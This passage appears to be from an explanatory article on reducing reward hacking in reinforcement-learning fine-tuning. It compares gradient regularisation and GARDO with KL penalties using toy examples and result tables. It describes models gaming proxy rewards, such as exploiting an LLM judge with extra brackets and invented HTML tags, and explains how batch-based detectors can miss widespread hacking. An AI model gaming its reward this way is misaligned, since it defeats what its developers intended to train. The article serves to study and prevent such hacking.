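2. Near a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, any such pair exposes an error in the proxy.

For the third step, Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the Bradley–Terry loss, which measures how badly a reward model predicts preferences. Suppose that a share p of response pairs are at most a distance d apart but differ by more than K in proxy reward, and that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. If K is greater than L·d, the proxy's loss exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

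2·(σ(K) − σ(L·d))²·p

where σ is the same function as in DPO's loss. Removing these sharp pairs removes one source of error, but a proxy without them can still be wrong. The method therefore complements a Wasserstein penalty, which fails when a bad response is right beside a good one.

The second step assumes that actions are continuous and that the policy adds Gaussian noise to them, which isn't true of language models. The third step requires a distance measure under which the true reward is smooth. Ackermann and colleagues suggest a distance based on meaning, but acknowledge that a mathematics problem may have only one correct final answer, so the true reward can jump between similar responses.

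### A flat hack

The three-answer example shows why the path of training matters. The model has one adjustable parameter for each answer, and each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its parameter. A policy that always hacks has the highest possible proxy reward and a gradient of zero, because small parameter changes no longer affect what it does. It is therefore the best policy under the penalised objective for every γ.

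Training may still fail to reach the policy that always hacks. With γ = 1, small steps from the base policy lead to about 97% good answers and 3% hacks, for a true reward of 0.82. To go further, training would have to pass through policies that hack about half the time, where the gradient is so steep that the penalty outweighs the gain in proxy reward. The penalty grows with the square of the difference in scores, so it resists a move to a hack that scores 10 much more strongly than a move to a good answer that scores 1. If the hack scored only 2, the same γ would not keep the policy from always hacking.

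If a proxy has flat but incorrect maxima, a low gradient would give false reassurance, and gradient regularisation could even cause reward hacking. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk in general terms but did not observe it in their experiments.

### Comparison with a KL penalty

The experiments covered a learned reward model, a rule-based check and a language-model judge. For the learned reward model, the table gives win rates against reference responses on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. For the other two, it gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

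| Proxy reward | Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rules | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

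Gradient regularisation performed best in every comparison. With rule-based rewards, the KL penalty did worse than no penalty, which fits some developers' decision to drop it. Without regularisation, the smaller model concentrated on the formatting reward at the expense of accuracy. The judge was easier to exploit than the rule-based rewards. Unregularised models learned to exploit it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient grew as they started doing so.

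The comparison with KL is fairest for the learned rewards, where the researchers tuned each method. They repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with two more reward models, and gradient regularisation's lead over KL ranged from 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points. On GSM8K, they reused the KL coefficient of 0.05 from the earlier experiments and used a lower learning rate for KL than for gradient regularisation. A better-tuned KL penalty might have narrowed the gap.

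An experiment on the TL;DR summarisation task also directly supports the link between flatness and accuracy. The researchers labelled the current policy's responses with a gold reward model and measured how well the proxy predicted these labels. Strong gradient regularisation made the proxy more accurate on these responses than on the initial policy's. Neither a KL penalty nor resetting the penalty's reference policy achieved this.

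Other results fit the theory less well. To save time, the method estimates the gradient's slope by changing the parameters slightly and reusing the same responses. Sampling new responses would follow the mathematics more closely, but in single runs on TL;DR it lowered the best win rate from 58.4% to 53.0%. Changing all the parameters, instead of only those in the model's main layers, lowered it to 53.6%. These choices matter more than the flatness argument suggests, although sampling new responses also makes the gradient estimate noisier.

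*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) also supports the premise, in this case for image generators, by flattening the reward model itself. Training on the original reward model raised that model's score but worsened other quality measures, while training on the flattened one improved all of them. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies a related technique to language models with rule-checked rewards, but its aim is to stop training from narrowing the distribution of responses.

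Ackermann and colleagues propose their method as a complete replacement for the KL penalty, and they use no KL penalty in their main tests. The method adds little computing time. In one mathematics experiment, each policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

### Penalising only suspicious samples

GARDO (December 2025) keeps the KL penalty but applies it to few samples. He and colleagues developed it for *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps to produce an image. They argue that only samples with falsely high scores need a penalty, so the rest should be free to move away from the base policy.

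GARDO finds suspicious images by comparing the proxy with two other reward models, Aesthetic and ImageReward. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy, then subtracts the average share it beats on the other two. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% and 30% on the others has a gap of 70 percentage points. At first, the KL penalty applies to the 10% of images with the largest gaps. The three models can score on different scales because the method uses only rankings. Training never maximises the two auxiliary scores.

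In the three-answer example, a simple version of this selective penalty with β = 5 achieves a true reward of 0.99 if the detector always flags the hack and nothing else. The policy hacks 0.2% of the time and otherwise gives the good answer. An ordinary KL penalty with the same β achieves a true reward of 0.082, because it also penalises the policy for shifting towards the good answer.

GARDO also replaces the reference policy with the current one after 100 steps, or sooner if the KL divergence passes a threshold. This stops the penalty from growing as the model improves, but it allows unlimited drift. Ackermann and colleagues show that training to the optimum k times, resetting the reference policy after each round, gives the same policy as a single KL penalty with coefficient β/k. In the example with the perfect detector, each round multiplies the hack's probability by about 2.2. The policy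 hacks 60% of the time after eight rounds and 100% of the time after nine.

Training rarely reaches the optimum between resets, and the path it takes can affect the result. When Ackermann and colleagues added resets to ordinary KL-penalised training on TL;DR, the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening the penalty did not produce the same gain. They attribute the difference to flatter maxima, so resets may help for a reason unrelated to distance from the base policy.

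GARDO's third component encourages variety. It multiplies the training signal for above-average images by their distance from the most similar image in the group.

### What GARDO gained

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and two proxy rewards. One checks whether an image contains the requested text, and the other, GenEval, checks details such as the number, colour and position of objects. The table also gives scores from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that neither the proxies nor the detector used.

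| Training | Text: proxy | Text: HPSv3 | GenEval: proxy | GenEval: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| KL penalty on every sample | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the variety term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO learned the tasks about as quickly as training without a penalty and lost much less quality. On GenEval, though, GARDO lowered the HPSv3 score below the base model's, while the ordinary KL penalty raised it. Much of GARDO's protection came from the variety term rather than from the selective penalty and the resets. The KL runs used a coefficient of 0.01 and GARDO used 0.04, since a stronger penalty does less harm when it applies to few samples.

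GARDO's advantage was clearer in a test with another algorithm, DiffusionNFT. After 400 steps, the model trained with GARDO scored 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3. The model trained with an ordinary KL penalty reached only 0.90 and 10.04 after 1,200 steps. In the counting experiment, where training covered one to nine objects, the model trained with GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the model trained without a penalty and 1% for the base model.

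*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) also reports that an adaptive KL penalty reduced hacking in DiffusionNFT while keeping rewards high. Adjusting the penalty may therefore be enough to recover most of the lost learning speed in image generators.

### Whether the detector notices the hack

GARDO relies on its auxiliary models to give low scores to images that the proxy overrates. Because these models score overall appearance, they probably penalise the blurred backgrounds and visual noise that come from training on text accuracy. They are less likely to penalise flaws that people also rate highly, such as excessive detail. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that image generators exploited a wide range of rewards, producing unrealistic images full of artefacts that still scored highly. Two auxiliary models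 could therefore share a weakness with the proxy. He et al. name the dependence on these models as the method's main limitation.

Their evaluation only partly tests this. It includes Aesthetic and ImageReward among the "unseen" measures of quality, although the detector uses both to choose which images to penalise. HPSv3, PickScore and ClipScore are more independent checks.

Comparing images only within a batch also misses flaws that every image shares, because such a flaw gives no image an advantage over the others and so does not affect the gaps. GARDO is meant to adapt by penalising more samples when the average gap in a batch is unusually high. But by the paper's definition, the share of the batch that an image beats averages about one half on every reward model, apart from ties. The average gap is therefore close to zero however much the model hacks, so this adjustment cannot detect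 when hacking becomes widespread.
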